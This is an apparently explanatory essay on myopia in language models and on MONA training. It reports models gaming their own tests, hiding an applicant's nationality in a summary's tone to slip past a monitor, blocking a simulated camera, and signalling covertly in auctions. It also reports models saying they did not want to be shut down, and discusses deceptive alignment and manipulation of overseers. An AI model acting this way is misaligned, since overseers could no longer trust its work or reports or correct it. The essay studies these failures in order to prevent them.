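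In a comment, Caspar Oesterheld used a toy model to show why preparing for later tokens doesn't amount to steering the text. One shared component reads a number n, and two predictors use its output to give the nth Fibonacci number and the one after it. For n = 10 the answers are 55 and 89. Suppose the second predictor is too small to compute 89 by itself. The first could help by answering 55.0000000000034, which hides the previous Fibonacci number, 34, in the decimals, so that the second only has to add 55 and 34. Training doesn't teach this trick, because the second predictor is given the true first answer from the data and the first predictor's updates ignore the second's errors. The shared component does serve both predictions, however, and if its capacity is limited it will give up some accuracy on one to improve the other. The model therefore prepares for later tokens in its hidden computation,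 but it isn't trained to choose its first answer to make the second easier.

Consequence-blindness holds only while the training text is independent of the model. More and more text online comes from language models, and a model that learns from such text may be predicting something correlated with its own behaviour. According to the post, it is unclear what a model should output in that case. This is a harder-to-analyse form of the earlier problem of self-influencing forecasts.

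### Asking models whether they would wait

The simplest test is a questionnaire. In December 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published one in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They used language models to write large sets of test questions, then put the questions to models of different sizes with different amounts of training from human feedback. In that training, people compare answers, a second network called a preference model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model is trained to give answers that the preference model scores highly.

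Some questions gave the model a choice between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later, and others presented Newcomb's problem. Hubinger, who worked on the study, reported that models expressed willingness to sacrifice short-term gain for long-term gain, and that they chose one box in Newcomb's problem. He wrote that most of the tendencies measured, including not wanting to be shut down, generally grew with model size and the amount of human-feedback training. He considered this some of the most concrete evidence then available that models were becoming more agentic in worrying ways. The one-box answers also bear on his earlier work with Xu, in which the two wanted an agent that always takes both boxes.

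These results are about what models say. Suppose a model has to choose between $50 today and $100 next month. It never receives either sum, so it gives up nothing by choosing the $100, whereas the robot in the grid example had to give up corner B twice. Waiting for the larger sum is also good financial advice, and an assistant trained to sound sensible would probably recommend it whatever its own goals are, if it has any.

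Another possible explanation for the effect of human-feedback training is that the language models were simply learning which answers the preference model scores highly. On many of the questions, the preference model favoured the more agentic answer more strongly than either the pre-trained or the fine-tuned language models did. Hubinger took this gap as a sign that later models would give more agentic answers. That is a reasonable forecast about answers, but a model that has learned to say it values the future has not necessarily learned to accept a short-term loss for a later gain.

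### Steering away from an unpleasant answer

In *Steering Behaviour*, Murphy and Kinniment (2022) tried to test language models' behaviour for myopia. They defined a myopic model as one that chooses each token to minimise the loss on that token alone. A non-myopic model may accept a higher loss on the next token to get a lower loss over several.

The researchers didn't expect purely pre-trained models like GPT-3 to be non-myopic. One commenter explained why. The probability of a two-token text is P(a, b) = P(a) × P(b | a), so its total log-loss is the loss on a plus the loss on b given a. Reporting the true probability at each step minimises both parts, so a model that looks ahead gives the same prediction as one that doesn't.

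The post's appendix suggests a test that illustrates this, in which the word "this" appears 10,000 times in the training data. It is followed once by a strange symbol and a long run of the letter a, and the other 9,999 times by ordinary English. A model that sacrificed accuracy now to make later predictions easier would favour the symbol. But raising the symbol's probability from 0.01% to 10% would increase the model's average loss on the next token by about 0.10, and later predictions would be no easier because the training text is already written. Sacrificing accuracy on one token for another helps only when the network has too little capacity to do well on both.

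Fine-tuning on whole answers is different because the model is judged on text it wrote itself. An early token that leads to an offensive sentence can lower the score of the whole answer. Murphy and Kinniment therefore compared GPT-3 with four InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

Each prompt described two options, labelled A and B, and told the model to choose between them with equal probability. In the test prompts, one option was harmless and the other contained profanity or false claims. The researchers measured only the probability the model gave to "A" and "B" as its next token. Since the letters themselves are neutral, they initially thought a model that avoided the letter of the toxic option must be anticipating the text that would follow.

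Across more than 1,000 prompts, three of the four InstructGPT models leaned noticeably towards the harmless option. GPT-3 didn't, and the InstructGPT models split their choices almost equally on control prompts. The prompts provide less evidence than their number suggests, because the researchers built them from about 32 pairs of options and 25 templates. They advised readers to widen the error bars.

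The researchers later realised that a myopic model could produce the same result. It might give the letter A a negative association because A appears next to toxic text in the prompt, without predicting what comes after it. OpenAI also clarified that it had made most of these models by supervised training on human demonstrations and on sample answers that raters had given top marks, so the models had less incentive to trade one token against later ones than the researchers had expected.

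The post describes a follow-up experiment, still in progress, that would better separate the two explanations. Some prompts would ask only for a letter, while others would tell the model to "say" the whole option, so that choosing A would mean writing out the profanity. If the model is only avoiding the letter itself, it should do so about equally in both cases, while if it is accepting a worse next token to avoid the profanity that would follow, it should avoid A more when it has to repeat the text. The post gives no results from this experiment, so it reports a finding about steering and not yet a test of myopia.

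Another commenter doubted that even the follow-up would settle the matter. If the prompt says that the assistant never says anything offensive, a model will avoid the letter of the toxic option just by predicting the next token accurately. A model fine-tuned to behave that way without the prompt will show the same bias, and the commenter couldn't see why only one of these models should count as non-myopic. The reply was that the bias is evidence of non-myopia only in a model trained on whole answers and not told to be inoffensive. The verdict then depends partly on how developers trained the model, although the test was meant to reveal something about the model itself.

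### Measuring preparation for later words

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024), Wu, Morris and Levine replaced the question of what a model wants with one they could answer by training models. Researchers already knew that a transformer's internal state at one token contains information about later tokens, and the paper proposed two explanations. In pre-caching, the network computes information that is useless for the current prediction, because it will help with later ones. In "breadcrumbs", the network computes only what helps the current prediction, and this happens to help with later ones too.

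To separate them, they trained networks with a stop-gradient in the attention mechanism, the part that looks up earlier results. Later errors could then no longer adjust earlier computation. They called a set of weights θ̃ myopic if

θ̃ = argminθ Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss at token i, the last argument is the weights the network uses at that token, and the others are the weights it used at earlier tokens. This is again Demski's condition for a Nash player, in which only the present computation varies. The researchers proved that training with the stop-gradient reaches weights that satisfy it, but only under mathematical assumptions that real neural networks don't meet.

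The first experiment used an artificial task to check that pre-caching can happen at all. At each step, a small network receives a random number x. Usually it only has to repeat x, but with probability p it has to add up sin(10x) for the previous ten numbers. It is hard for a two-layer network to compute ten sines at once, but easy to compute one as each number arrives. The network learned to compute the sines in advance even at p = 0.01, when there is a 90% chance that a given sine will never be needed. Its normalised error was 0.096, against 1.10 for a network trained with the stop-gradient and 1.26 for one that always answers zero.

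Real text was different. They trained several versions of the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens:

| Version | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Training with the stop-gradient | 3.40 |
| Trained only on the present token, but reading the ordinary model's stored results | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

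The myopia gap is the difference between the first two rows, 0.12. The ordinary model therefore gives the correct token about 13% more probability on average. The myopic model still gets about 94% of the benefit of reading the earlier text, so breadcrumbs explain most of that benefit at this model size. The myopic model does slightly better than the ordinary one at the start of a passage, where it can use all its capacity to predict the next token, but falls behind as the passage goes on. The third row shows that the ordinary model gives up only about 0.02 per token on its current predictions to improve later ones.

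The gap between ordinary and myopic models grows with size. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned open Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap widened steadily from the 70-million model upwards. The comparison is less clean than the one with GPT-2 because the Pythia models had already had ordinary training. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* reports a similar pattern from informal experiments at the company Conjecture, with four ordinary and four myopic transformers of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The gap was minimal in the smallest models and grew with scale, but the post gives no figures and warns against treating this as strong evidence. All these models are far smaller than current systems, where the gap could be much larger.

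This is a rare case of an exact definition of myopia that comes with a measurement. The third row measures a property of a particular trained model, which is closer to what Hubinger asked for in 2019 than a statement about training. But the definition covers only how a model trades off computing effort within one passage, so a model with no myopia gap could still have goals that reach across conversations, and one with a large gap might have no goals at all. Wu and colleagues suggest a more modest safety benefit. If everything a network computes at a token serves the next prediction, its workings may be easier to understand, and it may be less able to do hidden work while writing filler.

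### Choosing the rhyme before the line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, planned a rhyming word before writing the line that contained it. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To examine how the model did this, they had trained a more readable stand-in network whose components, called features, each respond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break.

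When the researchers then suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". When they injected the feature for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because their tool missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

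Smaller examples of planning turn up in ordinary sentences. A commenter on *Steering Behaviour* argued in 2022 that GPT-3 must look ahead to choose between "a" and "an". It gave "a" the higher probability when the answer was a tiger, but gave the two nearly even odds when the answer was an orangutan, a word that many people do write after "a". One of the researchers behind the poetry work, commenting on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, gave the example of "An astronomer" and pointed out that next-word prediction rewards this kind of planning. Murphy and Kinniment considered such a model still myopic in the sense that matters, because it looks ahead to the orangutan only to get "an" right.

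The poetry result rested on a few examples from one model that outsiders can't inspect. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using a simpler method. They averaged a model's internal activity over first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference to its activity at a single token. This changed the rhyme and often the words before it. After a line ending in "wing", one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

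The researchers also removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. It chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the rest of the second line had been leading up to that rhyme. They concluded that this kind of planning is universal and appears in models with as few as 1 billion parameters.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, were more cautious. They used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal state. In the largest models of three open families, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme far better than probes at the tokens after it. They then replaced the internal state at the line break with the state from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time, although with only five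 pairs of prompts the plausible range is 48% to 78%. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect. Those models took the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line, and changing the internal state at that word did change the rhyme.

The studies by Ma and Rui and by Maar and colleagues mostly agree about the facts, since both found that steering at the last word works consistently. They differ over what counts as planning. A model that only remembers which sound it has to match would change its rhyme under either kind of interference. The words leading up to the rhyme are better evidence of a plan, and Ma and Rui didn't test those.

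Both studies used a task that requires looking ahead, but on ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes were no better at predicting the token eight places ahead than guessing from word frequencies. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise found that how far ahead a model prepares depends on the task. Models trained on artificial grammars prepared mainly for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths held more information about tokens further ahead.

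The most useful result for inspecting a model for myopia comes from Qwen and Llama, where a probe could read information about the coming rhyme that the model didn't use. Hubinger's indifferent planner from 2019 can likewise predict being switched off without acting on it, so a probe alone would wrongly flag it as non-myopic. Swapping internal states can show whether a model uses the information, and Ma and Rui traced about 90% of the effect in Gemma to five attention heads, the small units that look up information from earlier in the text. But they had chosen the rhymes, so they knew what to swap in. Someone looking for concern about future conversations would have to guess what it looks like inside the model.

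### From one conversation to the next

Murphy and Kinniment concentrated on tokens partly because they thought myopia at that level would be easier to verify. They relied on Hubinger's argument that checking for per-step myopia only requires detecting whether a model does any multi-step optimisation, while checking for per-episode myopia requires working out how far ahead that optimisation reaches. The results on rhymes weaken this argument for language models, because even fairly small ones look several words ahead, which improves their text. An inspector who finds planning therefore still has to find out whether it stops at the end of the conversation.

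Another commenter thought the token-level idea was more a metaphor than a technical concept. Developers can generate text with beam search, which keeps several continuations and chooses the one most probable as a whole. This removes most of the short-sightedness within a sentence, but it is hard to believe the change would make a model more likely to betray anyone.

*Steering Behaviour* includes a definition of non-myopia across episodes from Aidan O'Gara, who had commented on a draft. Two pieces of text belong to the same episode if the model used one to write the other. A model would be non-myopic across episodes if it wrote something in one episode to raise its reward in another, for example by influencing a reviewer who would later judge a different answer. Murphy and Kinniment listed a test for this as a future experiment and said they would be really surprised to see the behaviour in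 variants of GPT-3.

The prisoner's dilemma that Krueger and colleagues used as a unit test has the right form, and *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS* (November 2023) applied their approach to language models. A commenter there raised a problem for any such test. A language model can write as many different characters, so a patient choice may reflect the character rather than the model, and the commenter knew of no way to tell which. Someone suggested in reply testing models on material so unlike their training data that they couldn't just be imitating somebody, perhaps in an invented language.

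## 2020 to 2026: training one step at a time on far-sighted approval

Inspecting a model for myopic cognition has proved difficult, but developers control how they train it. Some researchers therefore shorten the horizon of the training process without trying to find out what the model cares about. Rewarding each step only for its immediate result would normally produce a model that is useless for long tasks, so they also reward each step based on an overseer's judgement of where it is leading.

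The idea goes back to 2014, when Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which take whichever action their overseer would rate most highly after thinking it over. Such an agent relies on the overseer's view of what will work, whereas an ordinary goal-seeking agent works out for itself which action will lead to the best result, and that action may horrify its overseer.

Such an agent might still tamper with the ratings. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, whose method Xu and Hubinger had cited, proposed decoupled approval in 2020 to remove the incentive to do so. The agent carries out one action but asks the overseer to rate another, which it draws separately. Suppose one action secretly adds 5 points to the next rating. Normally that rating would be for the tampering action itself, so training would make tampering more common. With decoupling, the 5 points go to whichever action the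 agent asked about, so on average every action gains equally and tampering has no advantage.

### Ngo's case against myopic training

If the overseer already considers long-term consequences when approving an action, it isn't obvious what short-sighted optimisation adds. Richard Ngo made this argument in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020). He agreed that myopic cognition would be useful, but he didn't expect myopic training to produce it, and he thought the training was a poor choice for other reasons too.

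One problem with myopic training is that it makes the overseer's job harder. Suppose an agent sends an email. In ordinary training, the overseer can give the email a reward of 0, wait for the reply and reward that, and the learning algorithm passes the credit back to the email. In myopic training, the overseer has to judge the email straight away. Ngo expected that overseers of any competitive agent would judge actions by predicting their consequences, in which case they would do better to wait and observe those consequences.

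He also argued that short-sighted training doesn't prevent manipulation. Suppose a series of steps will leave the overseer with the false impression that everything is going wonderfully. If the overseer foresees that state and takes it at face value, every step towards it earns high approval. The agent doesn't have to be rewarded for planning ahead, because the overseer does the planning and passes on the result through approval.

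His most technical argument turns approval into an ordinary reward. If M(s, a) is the approval for taking action a in situation s, and s′ is the situation that follows, define the reward as

R = M(s, a) − γ × maxₐ′ M(s′, a′)

The last term is the highest approval available at the next step, times the discount factor. A far-sighted agent that maximises the discounted sum of these rewards ranks its actions exactly as M does, because each subtraction cancels the gain from the next step. So if overseers can give approval that is safe to train on, they can also give a reward that is safe for a far-sighted agent.

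Rohin Shah accepted the conversion and agreed that myopic training need not lead to myopic cognition. He still defended the training, because a small error in a reward can favour catastrophic behaviour and he thought a small error in approval rarely would. In a well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A person rating each move would not have approved of the circling.

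Ngo replied with the example of an agent that gathers berries. He argued that if the overseer approves of whatever should lead to more berries, the agent learns to acquire resources and power, as it would if berries were its reward. Shah answered that an overseer who saw the agent trying to take over the world would stop approving. Alex Turner added that a dangerous plan would need many independent approvals that happened to fit together. Ngo didn't think they were independent, since the overseer asks the same question about every step.

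They eventually traced their disagreement to whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thought they could, especially if AI assistance made the overseer more capable than the agent. Nobody in the exchange had experimental evidence, but Shah later became the senior author of the MONA paper, which provided some.

### How MONA works

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. They were concerned with hacks that need at least two steps, none of which is enough on its own. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward, but this fails once agents find strategies that people can't recognise as bad.

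An ordinary reinforcement learner chooses its action at step i to maximise

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … (up to the last step)

A MONA learner maximises only

rᵢ + Aᵢ

Here rᵢ is the immediate reward and Aᵢ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The developers let the model work through the whole task, split the record into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and update the model as though each step were a complete episode.

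An example with invented numbers shows the difference. A model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer scores the tests from 0 to 1 and finds trivial tests slightly odd without seeing what is wrong with them. The reward for the second step is the share of the model's tests that the program passes.

| Tests the model writes | Score for the tests | Reward for the program | Total | Share of independent tests passed |
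|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Trivial | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.1 |

With no discounting, ordinary training scores trivial tests at 1.8 and thorough ones at 1.5, so the model learns to write trivial tests. At the first step, MONA scores thorough tests at 0.9 and trivial ones at 0.8, so the model learns to write thorough tests. At the second step, it learns to pass whatever tests it has. The MONA model earns less reward but writes a better program.

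Ngo's conversion gives the same answer. The reward for thorough tests becomes 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and the reward for trivial tests becomes 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2. Adding the second step's reward gives 0.9 and 0.8, so even a far-sighted agent writes thorough tests. It does so only because the conversion subtracts the second step's reward from the first's, which removes the benefit of looking ahead, as MONA does. If developers train a far-sighted agent on the approval without that subtraction, it will again look for steps that raise its later scores.

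Farquhar and colleagues also describe the change with causal influence diagrams. In the example, a path of arrows runs from the choice of tests, through the tests, to the reward for the program. MONA removes that reward from the utility of the first decision, where an ordinary learner would count it, but the tests still affect the program as much as before. The team proved that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its action's immediate result, the immediate reward, and the approval, but no later situation or reward.

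MONA thus gives reinforcement learning the arrangement that Demski had noticed in supervised learning. Like MONA, lonely causal decision theory cuts paths of influence, but it does so in the agent's own reasoning.

### Tests that are easy to pass

Farquhar and colleagues tested the two-step example on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, using 649 short programming problems for training and 500 for evaluation. The model first wrote ten tests for a problem, and an unchanged copy of Gemini scored them for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The model then wrote the program and was rewarded for the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. The copy's score for the tests served as the approval, and ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards.

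For the first 300 to 400 training steps, both models became better programmers. By about step 500, the ordinary model had begun to cheat. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Its program skipped the sorting and returned the list unchanged, which passed every test and reduced the length penalty by about 0.016. Later it settled on repeating one test and returning a constant. The MONA model earned less reward in training but did better on the independent tests. The team ran each method ten times.

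The set-up is artificial. Gemini could already solve such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to give training room to improve its performance. In a June 2025 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, the paper's co-author David Lindner conceded that nobody would build a coding agent this way. The team had started with more realistic environments, but the agents available then explored too poorly for reinforcement learning to work.

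Filan asked why the MONA model didn't write trivial tests, since a trivial test can be perfectly correct. Lindner thought the copy of Gemini scoring the tests mildly preferred thorough ones, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. Without that preference, both options in the example would score 0.9 and MONA would favor neither, so the model's choice would depend on its initial habits. MONA therefore works best when preparing for a hack lowers the score for that step, even if the overseer can't say why the preparation looks wrong.

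### Hiding an applicant's nationality

In the second experiment, the model read an invented application for a $5,000 loan, wrote a summary, and then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. A second copy of Gemini penalised the summary for any reference to the applicant's nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, and whether income exceeded expenses predicted it 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

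The ordinary model exceeded this ceiling without mentioning nationality. To find out how, the team changed the nationality on each application and kept everything else the same, including which decision counted as correct. The model's performance fell sharply, so nationality was affecting its decisions. The model seems to have conveyed nationality through tone. In one pair of summaries, the applicant was a 38-year-old teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. When she was Welsh, which made accepting her the correct decision, the summary described her finances favourably. When she was English, it described the same figures as leaving her very little to spare.

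The MONA model came close to the 0.4 ceiling, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance. Its summaries were also more neutral. The reward for the decision did not reach the step that wrote the summary, so training gave the model no incentive to adopt a tone that would help the later decision.

Farquhar and colleagues describe the ordinary model as learning to evade the monitor, but a run in which they accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty complicates that account. The model earned reward for mentioning nationality in that run, but it still left nationality out and signalled it through tone. The researchers suspect that Gemini already tended to avoid the subject. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training can produce hidden signals between steps, but weaker evidence that the monitor caused the model to hide them.

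Filan also wondered why the MONA model didn't pick up signals by accident. Any summary might vary slightly with nationality, and MONA rewards the second step for noticing the variation. Lindner guessed that the training was too weak to find such traces and that stronger training might find them. Nationality is a single yes-or-no fact in this data, so it could leak by accident more easily than a complicated message.

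### Blocking the camera

The language-model experiments had only two steps, so the team used a simulated grid to study longer plans. In Camera Dropbox, an agent on a four-by-four board pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each move, and an episode lasts at most 50 moves. The designers want one box in the hole, but an agent can push a box in front of the camera first and then put both in. If the honest route takes 10 moves and the hack takes 25, the honest route earns 0.90 and the hack earns 1.75.

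The researchers set the approval by calculating how much reward a well-behaved agent, one that only pushes in a single box, could expect from each position. Blocking the camera doesn't bring that agent any closer to its goal, so doing so earns no extra approval. A MONA agent that looked one move ahead pushed in one box and stopped.

The researchers then lengthened the horizon, up to the full 50 moves. The agent began to hack once its horizon was long enough to connect blocking the camera with the second box. When the researchers added large random errors to the approval, an agent that looked only one move ahead often failed at the task, but a somewhat longer horizon made up for the errors without leading to hacks. Lindner put the workable range at about 5 to 15 moves. The errors did less harm than he had expected, but random errors are probably the mildest kind. An overseer who consistently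 favoured moves that prepare for a hack would be more dangerous, and the experiment didn't include one.

The contrast also held when the team replaced the exact calculations with a neural network and a standard policy-gradient method. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated the final rates from the team's released data. The ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent hacked in none and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

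To test whether MONA avoids reward hacking only because the agent never discovers the hack, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from an agent that always hacked. It unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch. This is the clearest evidence that the shorter horizon changes what training reinforces, rather than just keeping the agent from discovering hacks.

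A fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, gave no clear result. The team expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, sometimes covertly signaling their limits through the size of their opening bids, but they went back to bidding up to their limits, as agents trained with MONA also did.

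### Why the overseer must not wait for the result

The approval in these experiments came from judging each step without seeing its results. In 2020, Shah had suggested that an overseer could give better-informed ratings by watching the whole task before rating each action. Ngo called this "semi-myopia" and warned that it gave up the protection against manipulation. If twenty steps of manipulation end in a situation the overseer likes, the overseer will approve of all twenty.

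The loan experiment supports Ngo on this. In one form of approval, an unchanged model read the summary and made the decision, and the reward for the summary was the score of that decision. The trained model could no longer benefit from cooperating with its later self, but it learned to cooperate with the unchanged model instead. It wrote summaries in a tone that led that model to the decision that the applicant's nationality predicted, and changing the nationality again changed the outcome.

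Farquhar and colleagues list six ways of arriving at the approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the task personally after this step | Rejects good steps that the overseer couldn't follow up |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on | Depends on how well the overseer judges plans |
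| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high score and not report that cheating is behind it |
| Finishes the task personally, for real or in a simulation, and uses the score | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulation and uses the score | Has nearly the same incentives as ordinary training |
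| Lets the agent finish for real and uses the score | Is ordinary training |

They expected the second method to be the right one in many cases, and their main experiments imitate it. The loan experiment with the unchanged model is an example of the fourth. The paper does not test the other methods, so the order of the list rests more on argument than on experimental results.

### What the overseer fails to foresee

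Filan put Ngo's objection to Lindner using a version of the propaganda novel in which the overseer rates one paragraph at a time. The overseer approves each paragraph because they expect the finished book to sell well, without realising that it will sell well because it is effective propaganda. Lindner agreed that a model that wrote such a book would score at least as well under MONA as an honest one, but he thought training was unlikely to produce such a model. Gradient descent makes small changes that each earn a little more approval, and he expected the early steps of a manipulative plan to look worse to the overseer than the early steps of a sensible one.

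Filan wasn't sure, and imagined an AI that designs chemicals and stumbles on one that makes people slightly woozy and agreeable. An overseer who predicts "I will like this" might approve it, and each small increase in the effect would earn a little more approval. Lindner replied that in this example the later reward is leaking into the approval, as it does in the lower rows of the table.

Together they worked out that an overseer is in most danger when partly informed. The two-step example shows why. Suppose the overseer's approval for the tests is the score for the tests plus a forecast of how good the program will be:

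| What the overseer foresees | Approval for thorough tests | Approval for trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the tests | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| How well the program will do on the model's own tests | 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 | 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8 |
| How well the program will really work | 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 | 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 |

An overseer who foresees nothing and one who foresees everything both prefer the thorough tests. The overseer in the middle row can predict a high score but can't see that it will be meaningless, so MONA reinforces the hack. Lindner thought this combination would be unusual in a person who thinks a plan through, but he accepted that a prediction market could produce it. Filan suggested that it could also arise if an AI proposed setting up a company or a piece of software to pursue some target. The overseer might correctly predict that it would hit the target but have no idea how.

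Ngo's question therefore has a fairly precise answer. Approval gives the agent the overseer's foresight, and the short horizon stops training from adding foresight that the overseer lacks. Both methods used identical rewards in the first two experiments, so the difference in results came from the horizon alone. Ngo is still right that the method can't correct an overseer who is wrong about where a step leads. Lindner's claim that training rarely exploits such errors is plausible for the small models in the paper, but those models had little ability to find steps that an overseer would approve by mistake.

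### Hacks inside a single step

MONA does not prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each of its own test inputs and printed the expected answer. Both methods allow this, and the penalty for long programs limited it. Sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells users what they want to hear, is also a one-step hack, because a single flattering answer earns the reward.

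Farquhar and colleagues argue that one-step hacks are easier to notice, since a model has fewer ways to mislead someone in one step than in ten. That makes step length the most important safety decision. A step could be one move in a game, one reply or a day's work, and a capable agent could do a lot of damage in a day. Lindner advised choosing the longest step in which the model could neither cause a catastrophe nor set up a plan that people couldn't undo. Better tools for overseers would allow longer steps.

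He also remarked that training chatbots on human feedback is already "kind of MONA", because developers usually optimise one reply at a time. For an agent that does research, he suggested rating its approach after an hour instead of its result after a day. The overseer would then make perhaps 24 judgements for every one before, and Lindner expected the cost of these judgements would probably outweigh the savings from simpler training.

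### The cost in performance

The researchers proved that MONA finds the best possible plan if the approval equals the true long-term value of each action under that plan. They also proved that if the approval equals the value of each action assuming that some expert then takes over, MONA does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it chooses the best next step at every point, instead of copying the expert's step as an imitator would.

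This helps with a weakness of the imitators Hubinger had hoped for in 2021, which can't use information that the person they imitate lacks. In the medicine example, a MONA model could point out that the bridge on the back road had collapsed, and an overseer who followed the explanation would approve of taking the highway. Lindner similarly said that he often sees research proposals that he would never have thought of but can tell at once are good.

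MONA will still miss strategies that nobody can recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the 37th move in the second game that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played in its 2016 victory over the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a mistake to leading players but turned out to be brilliant, and Farquhar and colleagues thought it would have been difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thought this a poor example because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously as soon as they saw it. He thought some of the opening moves that AI programs have introduced would be better examples, since people understood them only after following the play for about ten moves. He suggested training a Go program with MONA, using a strong amateur's judgement as the approval, and measuring how far the program surpassed the amateur. Lindner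 expected that such a program could become significantly superhuman.

A longer horizon doesn't always bring better performance, or a shorter one more safety. The paper includes a small decision problem in which the agent's first move commits it to one of two paths:

| Path | Reward at step 1 | Reward at step 2 | Reward at step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

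An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path. One that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9 and takes the lower path, and one that looks three steps ahead takes the upper path again. A myopic agent can do well in the long run by luck, but it can also begin a hack by luck if the first step is rewarded. The team therefore couldn't prove that MONA rules out any class of hacks, and Lindner said they never found assumptions they were happy with that would guarantee this. They considered a hack found by accident much less dangerous than one that training optimizes for.

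In early 2025, the MONA researchers didn't recommend the method for the models of the time. They advised developers to monitor for reward hacking first, but warned against training models on the results of that monitoring. Suppose an agent told to make money sends out ransomware, and a scanner detects the malicious code. An ordinary learner that loses reward for each detection may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. The researchers compared this to a weak dose of antibiotics, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. A MONA agent has no reason to compress the code, because nobody would see that step as progress.

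### An overseer that has to learn

In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from an agent that already knew how to behave, and a real overseer would not have such an agent. Heath, an independent researcher, instead trained two simple classifiers on examples, one to estimate the probability that a move would lead to the intended behaviour and the other to estimate the probability that it would lead to hacking. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

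None of the agents trained this way went back to heavy hacking. The best agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases, compared with 99.9% with the original approval. Heath attributes most of the gap to too little training. That agent trained for 1,536 steps, whereas the original experiments used about a million. Most of the results also come from a single run. An agent that can't yet push one box into the hole has little chance of pushing in two, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The classifiers may also have given too poor a signal to teach the agent anything.

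The design also departs from MONA's purpose because its classifiers need labelled examples of hacking, whereas Farquhar and colleagues wanted a method that works when nobody can tell that a hack is taking place. A closer test would train the classifiers on an overseer's opinions of individual moves and run for as long as the original experiments. Heath presents the results as a pilot, and his main contribution is code that makes such tests easier to run.

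### What the trained model cares about

MONA is a form of myopic training, and Farquhar and colleagues don't claim that it produces a model with myopic cognition. Their theorem is about which effects the training objective counts, although some of their wording comes close to a claim about cognition, as when they write that the agent doesn't "care" about the returns from later actions. They say that a trained model may still carry out multi-step hacks, because MONA only removes the encouragement that reinforcement learning would give. They cite Ngo for the possibility that a model has acquired a character of its own and pursues hacks that its training never rewarded.

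Lindner made the same distinction in the interview, agreeing that MONA concerns bad behaviour that training rewards. MONA therefore gives little protection against a model that is already deceptively aligned, which can earn full approval at every step.

Far-sighted approval might even make such a goal more likely. Carlsmith argues that training models to pursue long-term goals makes goals that reach beyond the episode more likely, and he includes training that uses short episodes to teach long-term planning. MONA fits this description fairly well because it rewards a model one step at a time for advancing plans that may take weeks. But a model could instead develop the goal of getting approval only for its current step, which would make it a myopic fitness-seeker.

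## 2026: models that seek reward only in the short term

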